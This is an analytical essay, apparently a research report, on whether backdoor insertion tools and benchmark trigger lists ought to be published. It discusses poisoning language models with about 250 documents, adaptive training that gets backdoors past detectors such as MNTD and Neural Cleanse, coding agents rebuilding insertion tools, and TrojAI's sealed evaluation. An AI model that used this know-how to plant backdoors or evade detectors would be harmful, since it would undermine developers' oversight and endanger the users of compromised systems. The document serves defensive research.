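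Someone who can train an image classifier can therefore almost certainly plant a simple backdoor in it. The people who lack the skill are mostly those who cannot train a network at all, and the framework was not written for them, since its users still have to choose a network design, supply data, set up the training and recognise when it has gone wrong. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" contains the people between these groups, who can run and adapt someone else's research code but could not write their own. The zone is probably narrow for image classifiers but may be wider for large language models, where training is more complicated and mistakes are expensive.

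In all these experiments, the researchers attacked their own networks using their own data, so they never had to get a backdoor into anyone else's system.

### Getting at someone else's network

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), which presents an attack that needs no planted backdoor, says that the vast majority of backdoor attacks require "at minimum, control over the training pipeline", meaning the data and steps used to make a network. That is slightly too strong, since an attacker who poisons public data needs to control only a small part of the pipeline. But the attacker still needs some access to another person's network or its training pipeline, which an insertion tool doesn't provide.

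In the press release from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Karra named two openings for an attacker, ready-trained networks bought from third parties and training data from elsewhere. Gu and colleagues examined the first in 2017 by looking at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-trained image networks. An attacker could edit its public wiki to add a network or redirect a link. Users could check a download against a published checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but 22 entries had none. For one well-known network, the checksum didn't match the file. Gu and colleagues suspected that the network's author had forgotten to update the checksum. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

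Reese and colleagues describe several other ways to get access to a model or its training. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace the pictures. The security company Wiz found flaws at SAP and Hugging Face that let its researchers reach other customers' private models. Insiders already have access, and according to press reports, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's model training by tampering with code. These routes require money, hacking skill or a job at the right company, and someone with an insertion tool would still have to find a route.

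However, access is not always difficult, and a study from October 2025 suggests that attackers of language models need less of it than researchers had thought. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), this would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more.

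Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly damaged.

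A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was still vulnerable even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, roughly 620 times less than the 0.1% used in earlier work.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned models on harmful requests, with a trigger that made the models comply. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples.

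The results are limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model was small by commercial standards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the English-to-German experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

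### Why the poisoning study's authors published it

The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers knew that publication might encourage attackers, but Anthropic gave three reasons for publishing. First, defenders should not be caught unprepared by attacks they believed impossible. Second, attackers have to place their documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Third, attackers' main problem had always been getting their material into a training set, rather than the number of documents they needed. According to Anthropic, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer.

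Souly and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the attacks were already in the literature and that they were releasing no code or data that might help anyone carry them out. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a simpler reason for publishing, to raise awareness and get others to protect their models.

The amount of poisoned text an attacker needs is part of his access problem, which weakens the argument about access. One person can put 250 pages online, but would find it much harder to put up 260 million tokens and have a developer collect them. One very long page may also work less well than many separate pages. In the English-to-German experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in several separate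 steps.

Inspection is also harder than Anthropic's argument implies. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data it uses, and a defender is unlikely to find 250 unknown documents among hundreds of millions by hand. The stronger reason to publish is that developers who believed an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data would have had little reason to look for so few documents.

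The study supports the view that making the poison is the easy part of an attack. Its poisoned documents were very simple, and anyone with a text editor could write something similar. The finding that so few were enough was the useful information for an attacker. The researchers published that finding and withheld the code, which was probably less useful.

### Novices, saved time and ready-made attacks

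Ordinary computer security provides plenty of evidence that criminals use published tools. In 2018, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly reported on five publicly available tools that attackers had used around the world. One was Mimikatz, which the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote to expose a weakness in how Windows handles passwords. Intruders of all kinds now use it, including those skilled enough to write their own version. In 2015, the Turkish researcher Utku Sen published Hidden Tear, working ransomware meant for teaching. Criminals adapted it within months, even though Sen had deliberately left a flaw in its encryption.

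These cases are a serious objection to the argument that a tool is harmless because experts could build it anyway. A reliable public tool saves experts time, and novices can use it without understanding it. Saving many attackers a little time could increase the number of attempts, even if none of them strictly needed the tool.

But a ransomware program such as Hidden Tear is much closer to a finished attack than an insertion tool is. A criminal could send it to thousands of strangers, most of whom had computers that could run it, and demand money the same day. Someone with a backdoored sign classifier has to find a person who will install it, wait until it is in use and then show it the trigger, and it is far from clear who would pay them.

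Mimikatz is the better comparison, because intruders use it after they have broken into a network. A backdoor insertion tool would likewise be most useful to somebody who already has access. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors, who supply some of the examples for the later stages of a language model's training and whom an attacker might infiltrate. The case for withholding the tool depends on people like such a contractor, who may have access without knowing how to train a model. But he would not need most of the tool, because the developer trains the model and he only has to supply bad examples, which he can write by hand.

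The Poison Fountain campaign offers more direct evidence about ready-made attacks on AI. Since January 2026, it has asked website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned training data. According to Futurism, the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the organisers promise a practically endless supply. Website owners need no knowledge of machine learning to take part. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the campaign, and Red Hot Cyber identifies that research as Anthropic's October 2025 study.

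About three months after the researchers published their finding, activists were using it to justify a real attempt at poisoning. They aim to make models worse in general and are not planting backdoors. It is unclear whether they have damaged any model, since AI companies may be able to filter out the poisoned data. But the campaign supports the claim that a ready-made kit can recruit people who lack skill. It gives less support to withholding code, because the organisers did not need any code from the study. Red Hot Cyber reports that there are five organisers and that some work for major American AI companies, so they probably had the skill already.

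Attackers may also have alternatives to backdoors. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. The article used no trigger, and anyone could have read its false claims. Somebody who only wants a chatbot to praise his product can do the same and has no reason to use a backdoor. Backdoors are more attractive to people who need a system to behave normally until a moment they choose. An intelligence service might want that, but it would hardly depend on a university's software.

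### Rebuilding the tool with a coding agent

Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them and correct the mistakes. By 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rebuilding the basic TrojAI framework is well within what they now do routinely, although there is no well-known test in which an agent has done so from the paper alone. The paper by Karra and colleagues describes the modules and the main objects in each, the trigger patterns, the layout of the data files and the design of the digit network. PyTorch, a free software library, handles most of the training.

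An agent that refuses to help with attacks would have difficulty recognising one here, because researchers who study backdoors also routinely ask to add a pattern to some images, change their labels and train a classifier. An attacker can also run a model with downloadable weights on his own computer, where no company will notice what he asks for.

The case for withholding the code is weaker if a person can get a similar tool by giving the paper to an agent, because secrecy would then delay them by perhaps a day. An organiser worried about novices would have to withhold the description too, which would stop other researchers from checking the work.

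Agents also weaken the argument for openness that few attackers have the skill to exploit research code. An agent can install the code, fix its errors and explain the results, so more people can attempt a backdoor now than in 2020, and access matters even more for them. But they could make the attempt with or without the published tool, so the increase in their number is not in itself a reason to withhold it.

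Defenders can also use agents to rebuild a tool, which makes publishing it somewhat less valuable. But a published tool still helps researchers who need a benchmark, because two groups whose agents filled the gaps in a paper differently would end up with different networks, and their results would be hard to compare. Karra and colleagues set out to solve this problem. An attacker doesn't care whether his network matches anybody else's, so agents have reduced the benefit of publishing a basic insertion tool more for attackers than for researchers.

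This reasoning applies less well to evasion methods, whose success can depend on details that a paper leaves out. An agent would have to find those details by repeated trials against a detector. It may well succeed, but the published code would save it more than a day's work.

### The record of real attacks

No known real-world attack has been traced to the TrojAI framework or to any other research toolkit for planting backdoors. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts at poisoning. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that resembled a trusted one. TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

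Many reports of "malicious models" on hosting sites concern malware hidden in a model's files, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from a backdoor in its weights. The malware is ordinary harmful code, and conventional scanners are the first defence against it. The malicious models that Reese and colleagues describe carried harmful code and had no hidden triggers, so an insertion tool would not have helped to make them. Spammers have also gradually shifted what Gmail's filter accepts by adapting the messages they send, which is a kind of poisoning but doesn't involve a planted trigger either.

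The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, because the victim of a backdoor may never discover the attack. Investigators who did find a backdoor would probably need the attacker's own files to connect it to a toolkit, since a network's weights do not record which software trained it. The search of public repositories could also have missed backdoors, particularly in large language models, where TrojAI's weight-analysis methods worked poorly.

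The public record is better evidence about novices than about experts. If the framework had led to a wave of attacks by unskilled people, as Hidden Tear did, some of them would probably have given themselves away, for example by uploading networks with poor clean accuracy, copying a trigger from the example scripts or boasting. No such mistakes have come to light in the six years since the framework became public. A careful attacker with access to a company's training data could have used the framework without anyone noticing, but that attacker would also have had the least need for it.

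## Does knowing the trigger types help an attacker avoid detection?

An attacker who has built a backdoor still has to get it past the victim's detector. It might help to know which trigger types the detector's developers worked with, and a benchmark's list of trigger types gives a good idea of this. It might also help to know how the detector works, which the attacker can learn from its code or from a paper describing it. An organiser who hides the list of trigger types protects only the first kind of knowledge.

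Knowing which trigger types a benchmark covers helps an attacker if detectors do much worse on unfamiliar triggers and he can't find out which those are any other way. The first condition often holds, but outsiders without an organiser's list have repeatedly found which triggers detectors miss. In several experiments, attackers didn't need unfamiliar triggers, because they got familiar ones past detectors by training the network differently.

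### What a list of trigger types is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 10% of backdoors whose trigger type is in the benchmark and 50% of the others. An attacker who doesn't know which types the benchmark includes picks one of them 80% of the time, because benchmark developers tend to include the obvious triggers. The attacker's chance of escaping detection is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. An attacker who knows which types are included always picks a different one and escapes 50% of the time.

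Knowing the list therefore raises the attacker's chance of avoiding detection by 32 percentage points. This is the chance that the attacker would otherwise have picked a covered type (0.8) multiplied by the difference between the two miss rates (40 points). The gain would be small if the detector missed unfamiliar triggers only slightly more often than covered ones, or if the attacker would have chosen an uncovered type anyway.

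Hiding the list of trigger types lowers an attacker's escape rate from 50% to 18%, but only if the attacker can't infer the list from published detectors and papers. If three quarters of attackers can infer it, the average escape rate falls only to 42%. If all of them can, it stays at 50%.

A copy of the detector may help the attacker more than the list, because the attacker can keep training networks until one passes. With a covered trigger, each network has a 10% chance of passing, so 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one passes. Four attempts are enough for the same chance with an uncovered trigger. Reese and colleagues put the training time for TrojAI's simpler image models at 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so 22 attempts would take between five and nine days on one chip. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the detector catches every network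 with a certain trigger for the same reason, the attacker has to change the trigger, and the list would save some time.

### How narrow detectors are

TrojAI's evaluators tested each detector submitted to image rounds 2 (August 2020), 3 (December 2020) and 4 (February 2021) on the models from the other two rounds. The round 2 detectors from a team including Purdue and Rutgers universities did well on their own round, generalized slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. The round 3 detectors from a team including the University of California, San Diego, did well on that round's models but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4.

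Some detectors generalised better over time. By round 4, the Purdue and Rutgers team had detectors that did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3. The evaluators had expected this because the teams had by then worked with more types of model. But that experience did not always help, as another team that did well in round 4 still had detectors that generalised poorly to the two earlier rounds.

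The rounds differed in more than their triggers, so these results don't show how much of the narrowness came from trigger types. The evaluators partly addressed this in a separate analysis of 14 of the better detectors in round 4, where the choice of network design shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found detectors extremely sensitive to training settings, the model's accuracy, noise and the characteristics of the trigger. Trigger type is therefore one of several ways a backdoor can differ from those a detector was developed on.

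A 2024 competition isolated the effect of trigger type better. Its organisers put 16 backdoors into one image network, and entrants tried to reconstruct the triggers clearly enough for people to identify each one from eight options. The TrojAI evaluators entered a method they had developed mainly for patches. People recognised its reconstruction of a clownfish patch 92% of the time and of a smiley patch 82% of the time. For the four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, they succeeded 5% to 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most other entrants also struggled with these triggers. Entrants knew the backdoors were there, so the competition did not test detection, but the results show how much a method's success can depend on the type of trigger.

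No benchmark could close all these gaps by including every kind of model. For the image round of February 2021, the evaluators estimated that the settings they could control and had chosen to study allowed about 900 million different models. They analysed about 300, or 0.00003%. Training all 900 million at five hours each would take one chip more than 500,000 years. A detector doesn't need to see every combination, since many will be nearly alike, but an attacker can safely assume that any benchmark has gaps, and the list only shows where some of them are.

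Benchmarks also have a less obvious gap, because organisers usually include only backdoors that work nearly every time. An attacker may be content with one that works occasionally, for example if he can show the trigger to a system many times or if the system has many users. The TrojAI evaluators tested this gap with models they had trained but left out because the attack success rates were too low.

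In a question-answering round from August 2023, models were included only if their triggers scored at least 0.75. The triggers in the excluded models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the detectors did almost as well on these models as on the official test set, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The results were worse in a language-model round from April 2024, which required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams had perfect scores on the official test models, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but the results show that a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors can still do poorly on weak ones.

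Work from 2026 shows that some detectors still work only on certain backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested detectors on networks that locate objects in pictures, using backdoors that affect a whole scene. One existing detector failed in every scenario. Another's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.00, depending on the attack, the network and the data. The researchers' own detector was 100% accurate in most settings. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), methods that look for unusual activity inside a language model all scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of the older methods were close to guessing, while the new method was nearly perfect.

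In both cases, researchers identified a gap and then closed it. However, they tested the new detectors on the attacks they had in mind, and other researchers may still find gaps in these detectors.

### Finding the gaps without the list

Researchers have openly discussed the limits of detectors since TrojAI's first year. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Odyssey* that existing detectors "make strong assumptions about the types of triggers and attacks". They built a dataset of more than 3,000 clean and backdoored models partly to get beyond those assumptions. An attacker who read the paper would have known to look for triggers that violated the assumptions.

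Microsoft's scanner for language models, announced in February 2026, is a more recent example. It gets the suspect model to produce text, in case it has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and repeats them, then looks for recurring phrases that might be triggers. Anyone who knows this can see that the method suits a fixed phrase better than a trigger that can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this limit and notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee. On one task with more variable poisoned examples, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

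Other researchers then tested the scanner's premise on a less suitable kind of trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor responded to a user who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. They tested only the sampling step, so the result doesn't measure how well the whole scanner works. But they found a probable gap by using the published method, without a list of the models Microsoft had used.

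Researchers also publish weaknesses in detection methods, including their own. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model. Its limitations section states that the method assumes an attacker who isn't trying to evade it, and outlines how someone might try. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), researchers studied models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors for safety research. They found that these backdoors used the parts of the models that normally handle languages, so a detector that looks for abnormal activity could miss them. They argued that reporting this doesn't make backdoors easier to insert and may redirect effort towards better defences.

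Hiding a benchmark's trigger types would therefore protect little unless developers also stopped describing their methods and limitations, which would make their results almost impossible to assess. Secrecy might still be worthwhile if the detector is private, runs on the organiser's own computers and relies on trigger types that no paper mentions. TrojAI's early image rounds were far from meeting these conditions, since their trigger types and training models were public.

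### Evading a detector with a familiar trigger

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge included an evasion contest. Entrants trained 200 backdoored networks to read handwritten digits, and the organisers used a server to try to tell them from clean networks. The organisers set the trigger and target label for every network, so an entrant couldn't win by finding an unusual trigger. Each trigger also had to work more than 97% of the time.

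*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which entrants tried to make backdoored networks hard to detect. The server ran three detectors on each entry and counted the highest ROC-AUC, so lower scores were better. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.941, the organisers' own evasive ones 0.739, and the best three entries 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5. A detector that scores well below 0.5 ranks backdoored networks as cleaner than clean ones, so a defender could reverse its answers and catch many of them. The third detector, MNTD, did fall to chance, even though the server had trained it on the entrants' own networks.

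The organisers then used a method from one of the three best evasion teams to make 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored, and entrants from the detection contest ran their detectors on them. Three established detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while two of the entrants' detectors scored a perfect 1.0. One of those two came from the team with the best result in the evasion contest.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. That is encouraging, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new detectors, which may explain much of the new detectors' perfect score. The networks were also small and classified only digits.

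*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) let both the attacker and the detector adapt. The main target was again MNTD, which gives a network random inputs and judges from the outputs whether the network has a backdoor. The attacker knew how MNTD worked. For 20 rounds, he adjusted his networks to evade his own copy of the detector, which he kept retraining. His triggers came from the same distribution that MNTD's developers had used, so they were all of a type that MNTD covered.

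MNTD scored between 0.94 and 1.0 against ordinary backdoors on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands. The original detector scored between 0 and 0.19 against the adaptive attacker. As in the challenge, such low scores mean that reversing the detector's answers would have worked well, if the defender had known to do so. When the defender retrained the detector last, its scores recovered to between 0.28 and 0.88, with seven of the eight tests above 0.62. The adaptive attack also lowered clean accuracy on harder tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on digits but fell from 83% to about 75% on spoken commands, a drop that a customer with an accuracy target might notice.

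Sahabandu and colleagues also proved that, at the ideal end point of this contest, the outputs of backdoored and clean networks have the same distribution, so a detector that sees only outputs cannot tell the networks apart. Their experiments stopped well short of that point, and the proof doesn't cover detectors that examine the weights.

They then tried three other detectors, and this time a gap in the detectors' coverage did play a part. An earlier paper had pointed out that such detectors weren't designed for backdoors with a certain kind of effect, so the researchers gave their backdoors that effect. The score of one detector, Neural Cleanse, fell from 0.57–0.93 to 0.50–0.67. The researchers had also changed the training method, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. But they learned about the gap from a published paper, which an attacker could still read if a benchmark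 hid its list of trigger types.

An attacker may not even need to know which detector he faces. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed only how intensively a language model learned from poisoned examples, using settings that anyone training a network has to choose. They tested three detectors that had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a TrojAI round. Training more intensively than usual and training less intensively each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, a weight-analysis detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

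This was a gap in the benchmark's training settings. TrojAI's organisers had chosen those settings from the usual range, as most researchers would, so an attacker could guess this without seeing any documents. The type of trigger also mattered, since a single rare word was generally easier to detect than a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Yan and colleagues tested one fairly small model on two tasks, so the effect may not be the same size in large language models.

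Newer detectors make it harder to evade detection without weakening the attack. *EntropyScan* (2026) tested a detector for models that handle both images and text against an attacker who knew exactly what it measured. When the attacker made no attempt to evade detection, the attack succeeded 81% of the time and the detector scored 0.906. As the attacker put more effort into looking normal, both the detector's score and the attack success rate fell. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tested its detector against two adaptive attacks, with 240 backdoored models for each. Both attacks evaded the detector to some extent. The second reduced clean accuracy and attack success more than the first did, and the detector still caught some of the second attack's models.

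In each of these two papers, the developers chose the attacks on their own detector, and a determined opponent might find better ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* did, however, use an attack that other researchers had designed to defeat earlier methods, and its detector remained nearly perfect. Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences based on rules of thumb, which they say adaptive attacks easily break. They prefer methods with mathematical guarantees. By Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing such a method should do little to weaken it.

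### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Some defenders check training data before they use it, instead of scanning the finished model. A developer who receives data from several suppliers might train a small model on each batch and see whether that model misbehaves. A November 2026 experiment revealed a gap in this kind of check that is unrelated to any list of triggers.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests that didn't mention Michael. A model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never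 on the control prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model work out what the German trait went with, although researchers usually expect clean data to weaken a poison or leave it unchanged. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, and the model tends to connect the trait with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the name is what distinguishes the poisoned lists. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect in this experiment.

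They found a similar pattern in a small digit classifier. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. After training on the poisoned set, the classifier labeled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean examples of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. However, even without the clean examples, the patch almost always made the classifier mislabel the digits from 0 to 4, so a defender who tried the patch on those digits would have noticed the backdoor.

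An attacker who knew that a company tested each batch separately would have a reason to prefer poison of this kind. The finding doesn't show that the finished model is harder to scan, because Clarke and colleagues tested data and behaviour, not detectors. Apart from the digit classifier, their experiments used two small language models and covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The lesson for developers is to test the mixture that will go into training. They could not have learned this if the researchers had kept the result to themselves, and hiding a benchmark's trigger types would not have kept that result from attackers.

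### False assurance and the value of a delay

The main objection to hidden coverage is that it misleads the people who rely on a detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and there are no false alarms. If the attackers use covered triggers, the detector in the earlier example misses 10 of the 100, so about 1.1% of the models that pass have a backdoor. If the attackers have worked out the coverage, it misses 50, and the share rises to 5.3%. A customer who knows only the benchmark score will assume the lower risk, while one who knows the coverage can ask for a different check or decide not to use a model from an unknown source in a car.

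Mazeika and colleagues made a similar argument for running their evasion contest. If serious undetectable backdoors are possible, they wrote, "it would be better to know this than to be unaware". They also limited the contest to small networks trained on digits so that it would not produce harmful backdoors in advanced models. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that their findings could help people evade detectors, but thought identifying blind spots would help users understand the risks of other people's models. To address these blind spots, they suggested training detectors on examples from a wider range of training settings.

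Keeping the gap secret for even a few months might prevent some attacks, and many attackers will not read the literature carefully. The value of this delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose there are 10 attacks every six months, and developers need six months after learning of the gap to bring the miss rate for all triggers down to 10%. Suppose also that no attacker can infer the coverage. The table gives the expected number of attacks that escape detection.

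| Policy | First six months | Second six months | Each later six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the coverage at once | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tell nobody for six months, then publish | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Tell only developers, then publish after six months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Never tell anyone | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Waiting six months without telling anyone postpones the dangerous period and adds 0.8 successful attacks over the year. Telling developers first reduces the number of successful attacks to 2.8, from 6.0 under immediate publication. Permanent secrecy leads to fewer total successful attacks than immediate publication for the first two and a half years, but more after that.

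The result changes if attackers can infer the coverage from papers. Half of their attacks then succeed until developers close the gap, whatever the organiser does. Telling only developers leads to 6.0 successful attacks in the first year, the same as publishing at once, while both forms of complete secrecy lead to 10.

The real numbers are unknown, and six months may be much too long or too short for the repair. The Trojan Detection Challenge suggests that a repair can be quick when defenders have already been working on the problem. The competition's page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), reports that the final round ended on 5 November, twelve days after the first round closed, and that by then two teams had perfect detectors for backdoors that established detectors missed. For large language models, where Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, a repair could take years.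 A short delay would help little there unless developers already had a promising fix.

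## Why organisers seal their test models

The best-documented secrecy in backdoor benchmarks protects the test. Organisers want to know how well a detector works on networks its developers have not studied, so they withhold the networks, or at least the answers. TrojAI's organisers sealed their test models completely. Others have let entrants download the test models and hidden only the labels or the triggers.

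### TrojAI's reasons

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, called for proposals that May and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of network and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after round 0, from image classifiers in June 2020 to a cybersecurity task in December 2024. IARPA's four contracted teams took part, and outside teams could also enter.

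TrojAI's evaluators withheld the test models from the teams to keep the test automatic, according to Reese and colleagues. The programme was preparing for a customer who buys a network from an outside supplier and checks it with an automatic tool. Researchers who had the models could step in when their program went wrong, or solve some cases by hand. They might also notice signs of a backdoor in a model's inputs and outputs. A human investigator would be right to use such signs, but the programme wanted software that works without one.

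None of these reasons concerns attackers. In their lessons learned, Reese and colleagues call sealed evaluation crucial for blind testing, and again don't mention keeping anything from attackers. They do mention "malicious actors" when explaining the programme's design, but as a reason for openness. They write that attackers keep inventing new methods, so the programme needed help from researchers around the world.

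NIST's handling of the first sealed models fits this account. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message to participants on 3 August, the evaluators said that they would soon publish the test and holdout models, probably not before 10 August. Anyone who wanted the files sooner could get them by email. An organiser who had sealed these models to keep backdoors away from attackers is unlikely to have made that offer. But these models classified invented traffic signs, and an organiser with a sealed set of backdoored language models might have a second reason for secrecy.

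Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, discussed the risk of helping attackers in connection with the contest in which entrants built evasive backdoors. They argued that defences had regularly caught up with new attacks and that the competition's public resources would help researchers build on the results. They did not present the hidden labels in their detection contest as a precaution against attackers.

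### A round step by step

At the start of a TrojAI round, NIST divided its models into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training models with their answers and withheld the other two sets.

To enter, a team had to name a contact at its institution. It then packed its detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software the detector needs and runs the same way on different computers. NIST supplied a template. The team uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST, whose server checked for new files about every ten minutes.

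The server copied the container to a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a larger one, and cut off its network access so that the detector could not fetch outside data or send the sealed models to its developers. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running the entrants' software on government computers without checking it first. Reese and colleagues call this software "somewhat untrusted code", and it was the programme's main worry about attacks on the test.

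NIST compared the detector's probabilities with the answers, posted the score on the public leaderboard and sent any relevant logs to the team. In principle, the team could have learned something about the sealed models from these logs, so the secrecy depended partly on what NIST allowed them to include. The team could submit again after about 12 hours.

In the early rounds, NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout set. It published the test and holdout models after round 1, as promised. Later, it kept old rounds open for new submissions, and the evaluators decided when to run the holdout set.

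The public share of the models shrank over the years, as these detection rounds show.

| Dataset | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 240 | None |
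| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | None |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | None |

The evaluators reduced the training sets because a team with a thousand labelled models can train a detector that recognises features peculiar to one dataset, and a real customer will not have that many labelled models from a supplier. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean model and one backdoored model.

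Smaller test sets were easier to tune to. A team that submitted twice a day for a month would have had about 60 tries at the 12 yes-or-no answers in the April 2024 round. That round had no holdout set to check whether the team's score was genuine. Detectors for language models took longer to run, which probably reduced the number of tries.

### How NIST scored detectors

TrojAI's first measure was cross-entropy loss, which depends on both whether a detector is right and how confident it is. Let *p* be the probability the detector assigns to a model having a backdoor. The loss is −ln *p* if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. The score is the average loss over all test models, and lower is better.

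A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores ln 2, or 0.693. NIST set the pass mark at half of this, 0.3465. A detector would reach that mark by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% for every model.

Cross-entropy loss rises steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor has a loss of 2.303 on that model. At 99% the loss is 4.605, and at 100% it is infinite.

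| Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.378 (fails) |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.281 (passes) |

The detector makes the same eight mistakes in both rows and passes only when its developers cap its confidence at 90%. TrojAI's teams soon learned to do this and, according to Reese and colleagues, spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities.

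The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Its results could differ from those of cross-entropy. Among the better detectors in round 4, ten from the team that included Purdue and Rutgers averaged 0.326 on cross-entropy and 0.902 on ROC-AUC, while four from SRI International's team averaged 0.368 and 0.912. SRI's detectors ranked models slightly better, but their average cross-entropy was too high to meet the pass mark.

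### Did teams tune their detectors to the test?

In round 1, NIST ran every container that had passed on the test set on 100 holdout models as well.

| Team | Holdout cross-entropy | Holdout ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first entry | 0.225 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, second entry | 0.233 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.895 |
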